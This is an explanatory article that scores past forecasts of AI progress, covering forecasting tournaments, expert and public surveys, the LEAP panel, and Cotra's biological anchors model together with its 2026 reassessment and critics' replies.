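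By June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. The original MATH forecast for 2023 was 21%. Hypermind's forecasters had updated their forecasts after seeing Minerva, and this time the MATH result was within their range, but their MMLU forecast was again far too low. Steinhardt had publicly warned them that their median MMLU forecast, then 72.5%, was below what developers could probably achieve by combining two already published methods.

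Steinhardt and the Metaculus community did much better with forecasts they made in July 2022, which Steinhardt scored in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his own forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so he slightly overestimated progress on MATH and slightly underestimated it on MMLU. He ranks Metaculus just ahead of himself, followed by the AI experts in another 2022 tournament, the superforecasters in that tournament, and Hypermind's forecasters. Steinhardt was ranking himself among the contestants, and he used only two benchmarks. The other tournament had also asked about 2024 rather than 2023, so he had to judge its participants partly by what Metaculus expected for 2024.

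Steinhardt made his MATH forecast by listing improvements that researchers had not yet tried on the benchmark and guessing how much each would add. He could easily imagine them adding 14 points in total, and the actual gain was a few points more. Most of the improvements happened, but he had forgotten that developers usually train larger models on more data. This method relies on knowing what researchers are about to try, so it probably won't work for forecasts much more than a year or two ahead.

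### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the other tournament, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, let them argue, and asked everyone to forecast again.

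Teams competed for money, and the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Superforecasters were supposed to learn the subject from the experts, and the experts were supposed to learn to forecast, so that the two groups would converge. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that they did not converge.

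By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened. Four of the outcomes measured AI progress, including a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for high-school students, and performance on QuALITY, a benchmark on understanding long texts.

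| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI did better on all four questions than either the experts or the superforecasters expected. The experts gave each outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' forecasts. But better language models were behind all four results, so the evidence is much weaker, perhaps not much stronger than one question would provide.

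The olympiad result also has a selection problem. Forecasters predicted the year in which AI would win gold, and that question could be settled only once AI had won. Questions like this are scored sooner if the event happens sooner. If AI had still been failing at the olympiad in 2025, the question would have stayed open, and nobody would have counted it as an error of predicting too early. The three benchmark questions don't have this problem, because they had fixed dates.

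Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups made large early errors about climate technology. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture far more than they did.

| Measure in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
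| Cost of hydrogen per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from air (million tonnes a year) | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The same people in the same months therefore forecast AI progress too late and green technology progress too early, so a general habit of underestimating technology can't explain both errors. Experts were more accurate than superforecasters on AI but less accurate on both climate measures. They expected more change in every case, which helped their accuracy on AI and hurt it on hydrogen.

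Individual forecasters from both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but they did not beat two very simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts and may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. This fits Farmer and Lafond's finding that past trends are a good guide. However, many of the 38 questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely disasters that did not happen, and simple rules do well on both, so the result isn't direct evidence about AI.

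The institute also hoped to learn whose long-range forecasts deserved more trust, but participants' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risks humanity faces by 2100. The next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The forecasts for the computing power and money used to train AI also look much too low.

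### The AI 2025 survey

The forecasters in the next exercise followed AI closely. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, invited its newsletter readers and followers on X to forecast AI progress over the coming year, and 421 did. Their reward was a place on a public leaderboard. Epoch AI describes them as mostly junior. Nearly three quarters reported some professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half of the forecasters expected HLMI by 2030, whereas the median date in Grace's most recent survey published at the time was 2047.

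The first five rows of the table are benchmarks. RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine-learning problems, and a score of 1 is the level of human experts. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix problems in real software, Cybench consists of professional hacking challenges, and OSWorld tests simple computer use. FrontierMath contains extremely hard mathematics problems.

| Measure | At time of forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
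|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecasts were almost exactly right on two benchmarks and too high on one. They were 12 or 13 points too low on OSWorld, but that comparison is hard to interpret because OSWorld's maintainers changed most of the tasks during the year. The clearest miss was on Cybench, where some forecasters hadn't looked at the trend and others thought companies would hesitate to publish high hacking scores.

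The accuracy of the combined median forecast for FrontierMath is less impressive than it looks, because it came from two groups whose errors offset each other. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a new model, o3, that raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. Forecasters who answered before the announcement didn't know about this jump, and their median was about 30% below the eventual score. Those who answered afterwards overreacted to it, and their median was about 10% too high.

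The forecasters also judged their own uncertainty reasonably well. For each question, between 111 and 149 of them gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. For the five benchmarks, 70% to 87% of these ranges contained the result, close to the 80% expected of good forecasters. For revenue, only 58% did.

Forecasters underestimated revenue more than any other measure, even though they already expected unusually fast progress. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave them an outdated figure for current revenue. The three companies were earning about $6.4 billion a year at the end of 2024. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling from the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, but revenue grew 4.8 times.

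The forecasters had mixed success in predicting OpenAI's risk ratings for its own models. They gave a 60% chance that the company would raise its rating for cybersecurity and a 65% chance that it would do so for a model's ability to act autonomously, and it raised both. They gave only a 30% chance of a higher rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but OpenAI raised that one too. Many had doubted that a model could give much help to someone without expert training. The forecasters also expected public concern to grow sooner than it did, predicting that 2% of Americans would call technology the country's most important problem.

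### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. Its 339 experts include computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers. The institute chose prominent people whom governments would be likely to consult. About once a month, it sends new questions to the experts, around 60 superforecasters and more than a thousand members of the public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first surveys. The institute plans to compare the forecasters' accuracy as outcomes become known.

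Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and has been on the panel since August 2025, scored some of its forecasts in October 2026. The table lists the groups' median forecasts alongside the outcomes Todd reports and the institute's own figures. LiveCodeBench Pro is a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model completes with 80% success.

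| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score in 2030 | 75% | | 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score in 2026 | 14% | Below 23% | Below 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon at end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at end of 2026 | | $90 billion | | $100 billion by July 2026 |

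The forecasts missed most clearly on FrontierMath, where AI passed the experts' median forecast for 2030 more than three years early. Todd's forecast of 32% for the end of 2026 was more optimistic than most of the panel's but still too low, since models had already reached 40% by the end of 2025. Nearly a quarter of the experts did better than the median, having expected a score of at least 90% by 2030.

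The programming forecasts failed almost immediately. When the survey closed on 20 December 2025, the experts' median forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon afterwards. A reader noted in a comment below the article that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. Todd's later figure of 53% shows that the forecast was too low, but on a test this short, a few problems can make progress look much faster or slower than it is.

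When the institute asked about time horizons in April and May 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the research organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That result was above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and close to the other two medians. Todd had predicted six hours by the end of the year, and in October he still thought that seemed on track.

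The scenario *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred in most respects, but it underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would have revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Todd may have overestimated revenue. His median forecast for the leading AI companies combined was $225 billion by the end of 2026, which he thinks could prove too high.

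Progress in mathematics also surprised the panel. In the summer of 2025, the median expert in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-produced solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Many of the more confident experts had named that problem because the head of Google DeepMind had said his company was close to solving it with a team of mathematicians. The doubters pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, and many thought the rest required new concepts that language models couldn't produce.

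Some forecasters gave low answers mainly because of the prize rules, which require at least two years between publication of a solution and the award. Many doubters thought this made the 2027 and even the 2030 dates nearly impossible to meet, whatever AI could do. The median of 10% therefore reflects both forecasts of AI's ability and guesses about how the institute would settle the question.

### Forecasts that held

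Most forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and any effect so far has been too small to contradict them. In early 2025 Todd wrote that "most of the economy will probably continue pretty much as normal for a while".

Forecasts of AI use at work were a little low. Most panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. That difference may not mean much, because the uncertainty in the measure was larger than the error in the forecast. The economists who supplied the starting figure for late 2024 first put it at 2%, then revised it to a range of 1.6% to 6.6%.

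Todd's count of his own panel forecasts is also less one-sided than the table. Three of the five outcomes fell within his ranges, and in the other two, progress was faster than he predicted. He chose which forecasts to discuss, and he had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, so his case is helped when other people's forecasts prove too slow. But the institute is not arguing for that timeline, and its own reports describe the same misses on the programming and mathematics benchmarks alongside FrontierMath.

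### The panel's AGI forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute first asked the panel about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It reports that the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that agreement came, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

The experts also gave a 25% chance of agreement by 2039 and 75% by 2065, again assuming it comes before 2100. Including the 20% chance of no agreement lowers all three probabilities.

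| By | If the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall probability would pass 50% in about 2057, so "experts expect AGI by 2050" makes the forecast sound earlier than it is. The 2057 date is approximate because the medians may come from different people.

The institute used agreement as the test because no official body decides when AGI exists, and forecasts need a way to be settled. Panellists were therefore predicting other panellists' opinions. Someone who is sure that AGI will be on sale in 2045, but thinks that colleagues will take five years to accept it, should answer 2050. A panellist who expects AGI in 2045 but doubts that economists and computer scientists will ever agree on it might put the chance of agreement well below 80%. The delay could be long, since the definition covers every mainly non-physical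 occupation and somebody will always be able to name one that AI does badly. The panel might instead accept an impressive system that doesn't quite meet the definition.

This kind of question is easy to misreport, and the institute itself did so in 2025. Its white paper first said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the experts had predicted what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description. The institute changed the wording after readers complained. A predicted share is different from a probability. If everyone were certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", they would put the chance of a majority choosing it at zero. The AGI question does ask for a probability, but it is the probability of agreement rather than of AGI itself.

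Agreement may explain some years of delay, but hardly several decades. The panel's other answers from the same survey suggest that many forecasters expect progress to slow. When they were asked, the 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, which requires the horizon to double about every seven months. Their median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030. That increase is only one and a quarter doublings, so each doubling would take between two and a half and just over three years.

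The superforecasters expected eight hours in 2028, which implies a doubling time of 10 to 20 months after 2026. The public's median date for eight hours was 2037. Panelists did not have to state a doubling time and may not have noticed what their answers implied. A forecaster could also have good reasons to expect a slowdown, such as limits on money or electricity. But a fourfold slowdown starting within months of the survey is a strong prediction, and it is harder to trust because the experts' forecasts on other near-term questions ran late.

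The panel now expects AI to be somewhat more important than it first predicted. In the first survey and again in spring 2026, the institute asked how important AI would be by 2040 on statistician Nate Silver's ten-point scale, where credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters, who were the more sceptical group in 2022, now expect AGI slightly earlier than the experts do. The panel had made no earlier AGI forecast to compare with this one, which it gave four months before OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes solution.

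A forecaster can underestimate benchmark progress and still consistently put AGI in the 2050s. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, whose median for AGI was then about 2031, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that AGI is several decades away. They disagree mainly about how strongly a high benchmark score indicates the ability to do a whole job. Someone with Erdil's view could learn that AI had scored 94% on FrontierMath years earlier than forecast and have little reason to change an AGI date. That defence doesn't work for a panellist whose late date rested on slow progress in mathematics or programming. The eight-hour forecast may soon show how many late dates depend on slow progress. If Todd is right about six hours by the end of 2026, less than half a doubling would remain to reach the eight hours that the experts had forecast for 2030.

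## The biological anchors model: dating AGI from the computing power of the brain

Some forecasters calculate a year for AGI by estimating how much computing the human brain does, extending the trend in computer hardware, and finding the date when machines will match it. Critics can check each of these inputs separately, which they can't do when someone answering a survey or entering a tournament names a year without showing how they arrived at it.

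The roboticist Hans Moravec used this method in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He began with the retina, whose computations researchers understood better than those of the rest of the brain, and estimated that a whole brain performs about 10¹³ (10 trillion) operations a second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010 and human-level AI to arrive around then. Ray Kurzweil made a similar comparison in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He put the brain at 10¹⁶ operations a second and expected human-level AI by 2029.

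Supercomputers had reached Moravec's figure by 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, discussed the forecast in an imagined conversation with Moravec, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). The fictional Moravec argues that even two tenfold errors in the same direction would shift the date by only about seven years. At that rate, the 16 years since 2010 correspond to an error of more than 10,000-fold.

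Moravec compared the speed of computers with that of the brain. A fast enough computer could run a mind, but somebody would still have to create that mind. Developers now do this by training, which takes vastly more computation than answering a single question. Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model therefore estimates when a developer could afford the training.

### From the brain to a training requirement

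Cotra released her report for Open Philanthropy in September 2020. In her post *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that many of the inputs were uncertain. The report forecasts transformative AI, meaning software that affects the world's course at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. This is easier to achieve than HLMI, because machines could have such an effect while people still did some of the work.

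The first input is the brain's speed. Cotra's central estimate was 10¹⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations) a second, and she assumed that a transformative model would need about ten times as many. The next input is training compute, the total number of operations used to train the model. Nobody knows how many it would take, so Cotra made six guesses from biology, which she called anchors, and weighted them by how plausible she found them. The table gives her weights as listed in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022) by Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher. The last row comes from Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*.

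| Anchor | Training takes as much computation as | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain performs while growing up | 5% |
| Short horizon | Training a brain-sized model on examples that last seconds to minutes | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same, with examples that last hours to days | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, with examples that last weeks to years | 15% |
| Genome | Training a model that holds about as much information as the human genome | 10% |
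| Evolution | All animal brains performed in the course of evolution | 10% |
| None | Much more than any of these | 10% |

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to calculate. Thirty years is about a billion (10⁹) seconds, so a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP a second performs about 10²⁴ operations by adulthood. OpenAI used about 10²³ to train GPT-3 in 2020. The lifetime figure is only about ten times that, before any allowance for AI learning less efficiently than a child. Cotra gave this anchor little weight. The evolution anchor, at the other extreme, is more than 10⁴⁰ operations.

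Cotra gives most of the weight to the three horizon anchors. Training a model involves having it attempt a task, measuring how well it did and adjusting it. If the model has to work for a day before its result can be measured, each round takes 86,400 times as much computation as it would if the result could be measured after one second. Cotra estimated the number of rounds from scaling laws, which are measured relationships between the size of a model and the amount of data it needs.

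### When the requirement becomes affordable

Cotra combined three trends to estimate when a developer could pay for this much training:

- The price of computation halves every 2.5 years.
- The most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025, and spending then doubles roughly every two years. It levels off at 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, which grows by 3% a year.
- Better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result every 2 to 3.5 years.

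She based the spending trend on what companies could afford. The largest technology firms held $50 billion to $100 billion in cash, had market values about ten times higher, and could perhaps borrow up to half of that value. She concluded that one of them might spend $100 billion on a single training run in 2040. She derived the 1% limit from the Manhattan and Apollo projects.

Multiplying the three trends gives effective compute, the amount of computation a developer could buy, adjusted for improvements in algorithms since 2020. The table shows effective compute in three different years, assuming that better algorithms halve the computation needed every three years and that spending has reached its limit by 2050.

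| Year | Largest training run | FLOP per dollar | Gain from algorithms since 2020 | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 3 times | 10²⁷ |
| 2040 | $100 billion | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 100 times | 3 × 10³² |
| 2050 | $500 billion | 4 × 10²⁰ | 1,000 times | 2 × 10³⁵ |

By 2050 a developer could therefore afford about 10¹² times the computation that went into GPT-3. The chance that this is enough for AGI equals the share of Cotra's weighted guesses at the required computation that fall below that amount. Her full model put the chance at 8% in 2030, about 46% in 2050 and 78% in 2100. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives the model's median as 2052.

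Cotra's own median was 2050. She thought the model would overstate the chance of transformative AI in the first few years of the forecast, because developers also need data, testing and regulatory approval. It would understate the chance many decades ahead, because by then researchers would probably have found some other way to build transformative AI. She couldn't tell which effect was larger between 10 and 50 years ahead, so she used the model's output for that period as a rough estimate.

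### Growth rates against the size of the target

The compute requirement is uncertain by a factor of more than a trillion. But because effective compute grows exponentially, an error in the requirement affects the forecast date less than an error in the growth rate, as in the earlier example of task lengths. The table compares the effects of the two errors when effective compute must rise by ten orders of magnitude.

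| Yearly growth in effective compute | Wait for ten factors of ten | Extra wait if the requirement is 10 times larger | Extra wait if it is 1,000 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times (a quarter of a factor of ten) | 40 years | 4 years | 12 years |
| 3.2 times (half a factor) | 20 years | 2 years | 6 years |
| 10 times (one factor) | 10 years | 1 year | 3 years |

Halving the growth rate from one order of magnitude a year to half an order of magnitude delays the date by ten years. At the slower rate, making the requirement 100,000 times larger would cause the same delay. The estimate of brain computation matters a little more than the table suggests, because a larger model also needs more training data. If the data grew in proportion, a tenfold error about the brain would become a hundredfold error in the requirement, which would still shift the date by only two to four years at these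 two rates.

The estimated compute requirement affects the forecast date more when compute grows slowly. On Cotra's inputs, effective compute grows by a little over a third of an order of magnitude a year until 2040. Once spending reaches its limit, growth falls to less than a quarter of an order of magnitude a year, so a tenfold error in the requirement shifts the date by more than four years. This slowdown is why the model's probability rises by 38 percentage points in the 20 years before 2050 but by only 32 in the 50 years after.

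### Cotra's revision

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median ten years earlier, to 2040.

| Chance of transformative AI by | 2030 | 2036 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 forecast | | 15% | | 50% |
| 2022 forecast | 15% | 35% | 50% | 60% |

One of her reasons was that she had overestimated the price of computation. She had based it on an older chip, at rental rates higher than large companies pay, and had assumed that developers used only a third of the chip's capacity. Correcting all three lowered her estimate of the price nearly tenfold (2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5). By the arithmetic above, that brings the date forward by less than three years.

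Most of the change came from redefining the goal. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most of the work of AI research would be enough, because the automated researchers would soon build the rest. She also thought a model could learn much of that work from short examples, so she gave more weight to the anchors that require less computing power. Part of the ten-year change therefore reflects an easier target rather than faster progress.

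Cotra said the changes came largely from thinking and discussion, not from events. By the revision test, this suggests that her 2020 date was too late, given what she could have worked out at the time. Her main reasons did not include a higher measured rate of algorithmic progress, the input that later turned out to be furthest off.

### The tournament's forecasts as inputs

Several questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) resembled inputs to Cotra's model. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* puts the superforecasters' answers into the model and keeps Cotra's training requirements.

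| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 |
| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Spending on it doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Computation needed halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| **Chance the requirement is affordable by 2050** | **46%** | **20%** |

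The tournament's questions didn't exactly match Cotra's estimates. One question was about the retail price of a chip, for example, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large buyers get. This explains most of the difference in the first row. Spending had the largest effect on the result. At the superforecasters' rate, the biggest training run would cost about $300 million in 2050, and the first billion-dollar run would come around 2065.

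These inputs moved the median for transformative AI to about 2090. A companion post, Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (2023), puts the median at about 2080. The experts' inputs were closer to Cotra's but led to similar results. However, their most aggressive inputs gave a 51% chance of transformative AI by 2050, compared with 32% for the superforecasters' most aggressive inputs. So few AI specialists had answered that Hadshar used answers from experts in every field.

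Tournament participants also forecast the date of "advanced AI" directly, without using Cotra's model. The median was 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for experts. Advanced AI here meant a single system that passes a two-hour Turing test, answers expert questions, solves programming interview problems and quickly learns an Atari game. Superforecasters were far more doubtful about larger effects. In a survey after the tournament, they gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 and a 3.75% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a year by then. Cotra's model, run with their own inputs, had given a 35% chance that developers could afford transformative AI by 2070, so they evidently did not accept the rest of the model.

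The superforecasters' predictions about computing soon proved wrong. Epoch AI estimates that by 2023 the largest training run had already cost more than the superforecasters expected for 2024. Computation had also become cheaper than either they or Cotra had forecast, although Cotra was closer. Many superforecasters had multiplied current spending by a modest factor, and some teams argued that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for years. Some had used chip data so old that they predicted future prices higher than those already available.

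The billion-dollar training run that Cotra forecast for 2025 would cost more than ten times as much as the largest known run in 2023, and she had become less sure of the forecast after technology shares fell in 2022. Hadshar, in *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, judged the superforecasters' spending forecasts to be much too low and Cotra's a little too high. The superforecasters expected faster progress than Cotra only on algorithms, and there they were closer to the truth. Epoch AI estimated in December 2022 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving every nine months. But the tournament had asked about only one image-recognition task, so the superforecasters' answer may not reflect their view of AI in general.

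In *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, Hadshar and colleagues also tried the superforecasters' inputs in a later Epoch AI model, which estimates the training requirement from scaling laws instead of biology. The chance of transformative AI by 2070 rose from 35% to more than half. With Epoch AI's own default inputs, the model's median was 2036. The training requirement still matters, especially when the other inputs imply slow growth.

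### The 2026 retrospective

Scott Alexander reassessed the model in February 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He thinks Cotra was right about most things, including that AI would improve mainly because developers trained models with more computation, and he finds her forecasts of spending and hardware prices fairly close. He thinks her date was too late because she underestimated algorithmic progress. She had assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%.

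The numbers come from a 2025 review by John Crox, which compared the inputs of a later version of the model with Epoch AI's measurements for 2020 to 2025. Tom Davidson built that version in 2023 to include AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7.

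These rates are very close to half a factor of ten and one factor of ten a year. GPT-3's training used about twelve factors of ten less computation than would be affordable around the median date in Cotra's model. Closing that gap would take about 24 years at the slower rate and about 12 at the faster one.

| Assumption | Yearly growth | Time to gain twelve factors of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra and Davidson's inputs | 3.6 times | 22 years |
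| Only algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3 times | 13 years |
| All inputs corrected | 10.7 times | 12 years |

Correcting only the figure for algorithmic progress removes most of the difference. The rest comes from smaller errors in the same direction, such as ignoring that developers were running each training job for longer. The original median was later than the first row implies because Cotra expected growth in spending to slow. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's version, the median was 2030.

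Cotra had said that algorithmic progress was the part she had studied least. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match the best model of 2012. The requirement had halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year. Cotra lengthened the halving time to between 2 and 3.5 years because she thought researchers could aim directly at a narrow test, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative model. Alexander explains that the narrow test instead understated progress, because researchers had already made the easy gains on an old image task, while the most advanced models still had plenty of room to improve.

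The best evidence available in 2020 already implied a date that was too late, and her adjustment made it later. If she had used the 16-month figure unchanged, effective compute in her model would have grown by a factor of about 4.7 a year, and a trillionfold increase would have taken 18 years instead of 22.

Alexander notes that the corrected model's date of 2030 fits what many people in the field now expect. This agreement is limited support for the model, because AGI has not arrived and those people may be wrong too. Crox's measurements test the growth rates but can't test the twelve factors of ten, which still rest on Cotra's anchors. The 2030 date also assumes that growth continues at its recent pace.

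Alexander argues that progress since 2020 has made some anchors less plausible. He rules out the short-horizon anchor because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds, yet it isn't AGI. This seems too quick, because Cotra's horizon is the length of each training example, not the length of the tasks the finished model can do, and a model might learn to do long tasks from short examples. Cotra herself moved towards that view in 2022. Alexander's stronger point is that the high and low anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the date.

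### Replies to the retrospective

To compare AI with the brain, Cotra drew on comparisons between other technologies and their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. These suggested that technology was about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than nature. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* relays an objection from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, that most of these comparisons have nothing to do with the state of machine learning in 2020, so someone using them in 2000 or 2040 would have reached nearly the same estimate.

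This problem becomes worse if Alexander is right about algorithms. At Cotra's rate, 20 years of progress reduces the computation needed by a factor of about 100, so an estimate that can't distinguish 2000 from 2020 would be off by a few years. At 200% a year, 20 years of progress reduces it by a factor of more than a billion. The model adds up algorithmic gains from a 2020 starting point, and if that starting point isn't based on the methods of 2020, a more accurate growth rate won't correct the error.

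Another reader suspected that Cotra had chosen the date first. The reader thought that 2050 sounded reasonable in 2020, and that if she had assumed faster algorithmic progress, she would have changed something else to stay near that date. Alexander replied that she had little freedom because hardly any other research on algorithmic progress existed. This is only a partial answer, since she did adjust the published figure, and in 2022 she found several other defensible ways to reach an earlier date. But there is no direct evidence for the suspicion, and she published her inputs so that others could change them.

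Some critics had found the weak point before 2026. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that the model looked complex but depended on one or two numbers, and that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong ones. His main concern was the assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper, but he also mentioned the limited evidence on algorithms. In 2022, Hobbhahn used a halving time of 1.3 to 1.6 years, which was still too long. He also criticised Cotra for entering the growth rates as fixed numbers when she had given the training requirement a wide range. Because the date depends heavily on growth, fixing these rates made the model look more certain than it should have. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast.

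### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky's criticism was more basic. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he argued that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how quickly researchers learn to build minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. The first can be read off a graph, the second is much harder to measure, and "we know almost nothing" about the third. Ignorance of even one of them makes the forecast unreliable.

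He illustrates this with a joke law, under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were true, nobody could use it to predict when the world will end without knowing the current minimum.

He argues that the brain can't supply the missing number because evolution and engineers work under different limits. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to perform an enormous number of operations at once. A computer can perform billions of steps one after another, and some tasks take far less computation that way. He also estimates that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than physics requires for its computation. People who understood intelligence well could therefore build a mind with less computation than a brain performs, though a poor understanding might require vastly more. He also expected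 AGI well before 2050, because researchers would look for better methods if existing ones were going to take that long.

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that he treats the model as one tool for thinking about timelines, not as a complete forecast. He agreed that developers almost certainly won't build transformative AI in the brute-force way the model assumes. He values the model mainly for setting bounds. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, he argued that even some of the report's more extreme levels of computation will probably be attainable this century, so anyone who thinks AGI is centuries away needs to explain why that much computation would not be enough. This defence is reasonable, but it supports a much weaker claim than a median of 2050.

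A more direct answer is that not knowing the requirement causes limited error in the forecast date if computing power grows fast enough. Unlike the person in Yudkowsky's joke, who has no idea where the minimum IQ stands, Cotra could at least spread her guesses between the computation in a human lifetime and that in the whole of evolution. If computing power grows tenfold each year, it crosses even that range in less than 20 years. An early review posted with the draft adds that the framework can accommodate almost any view. Someone who thinks data is the main obstacle can raise the requirement and enter a trend for data instead.

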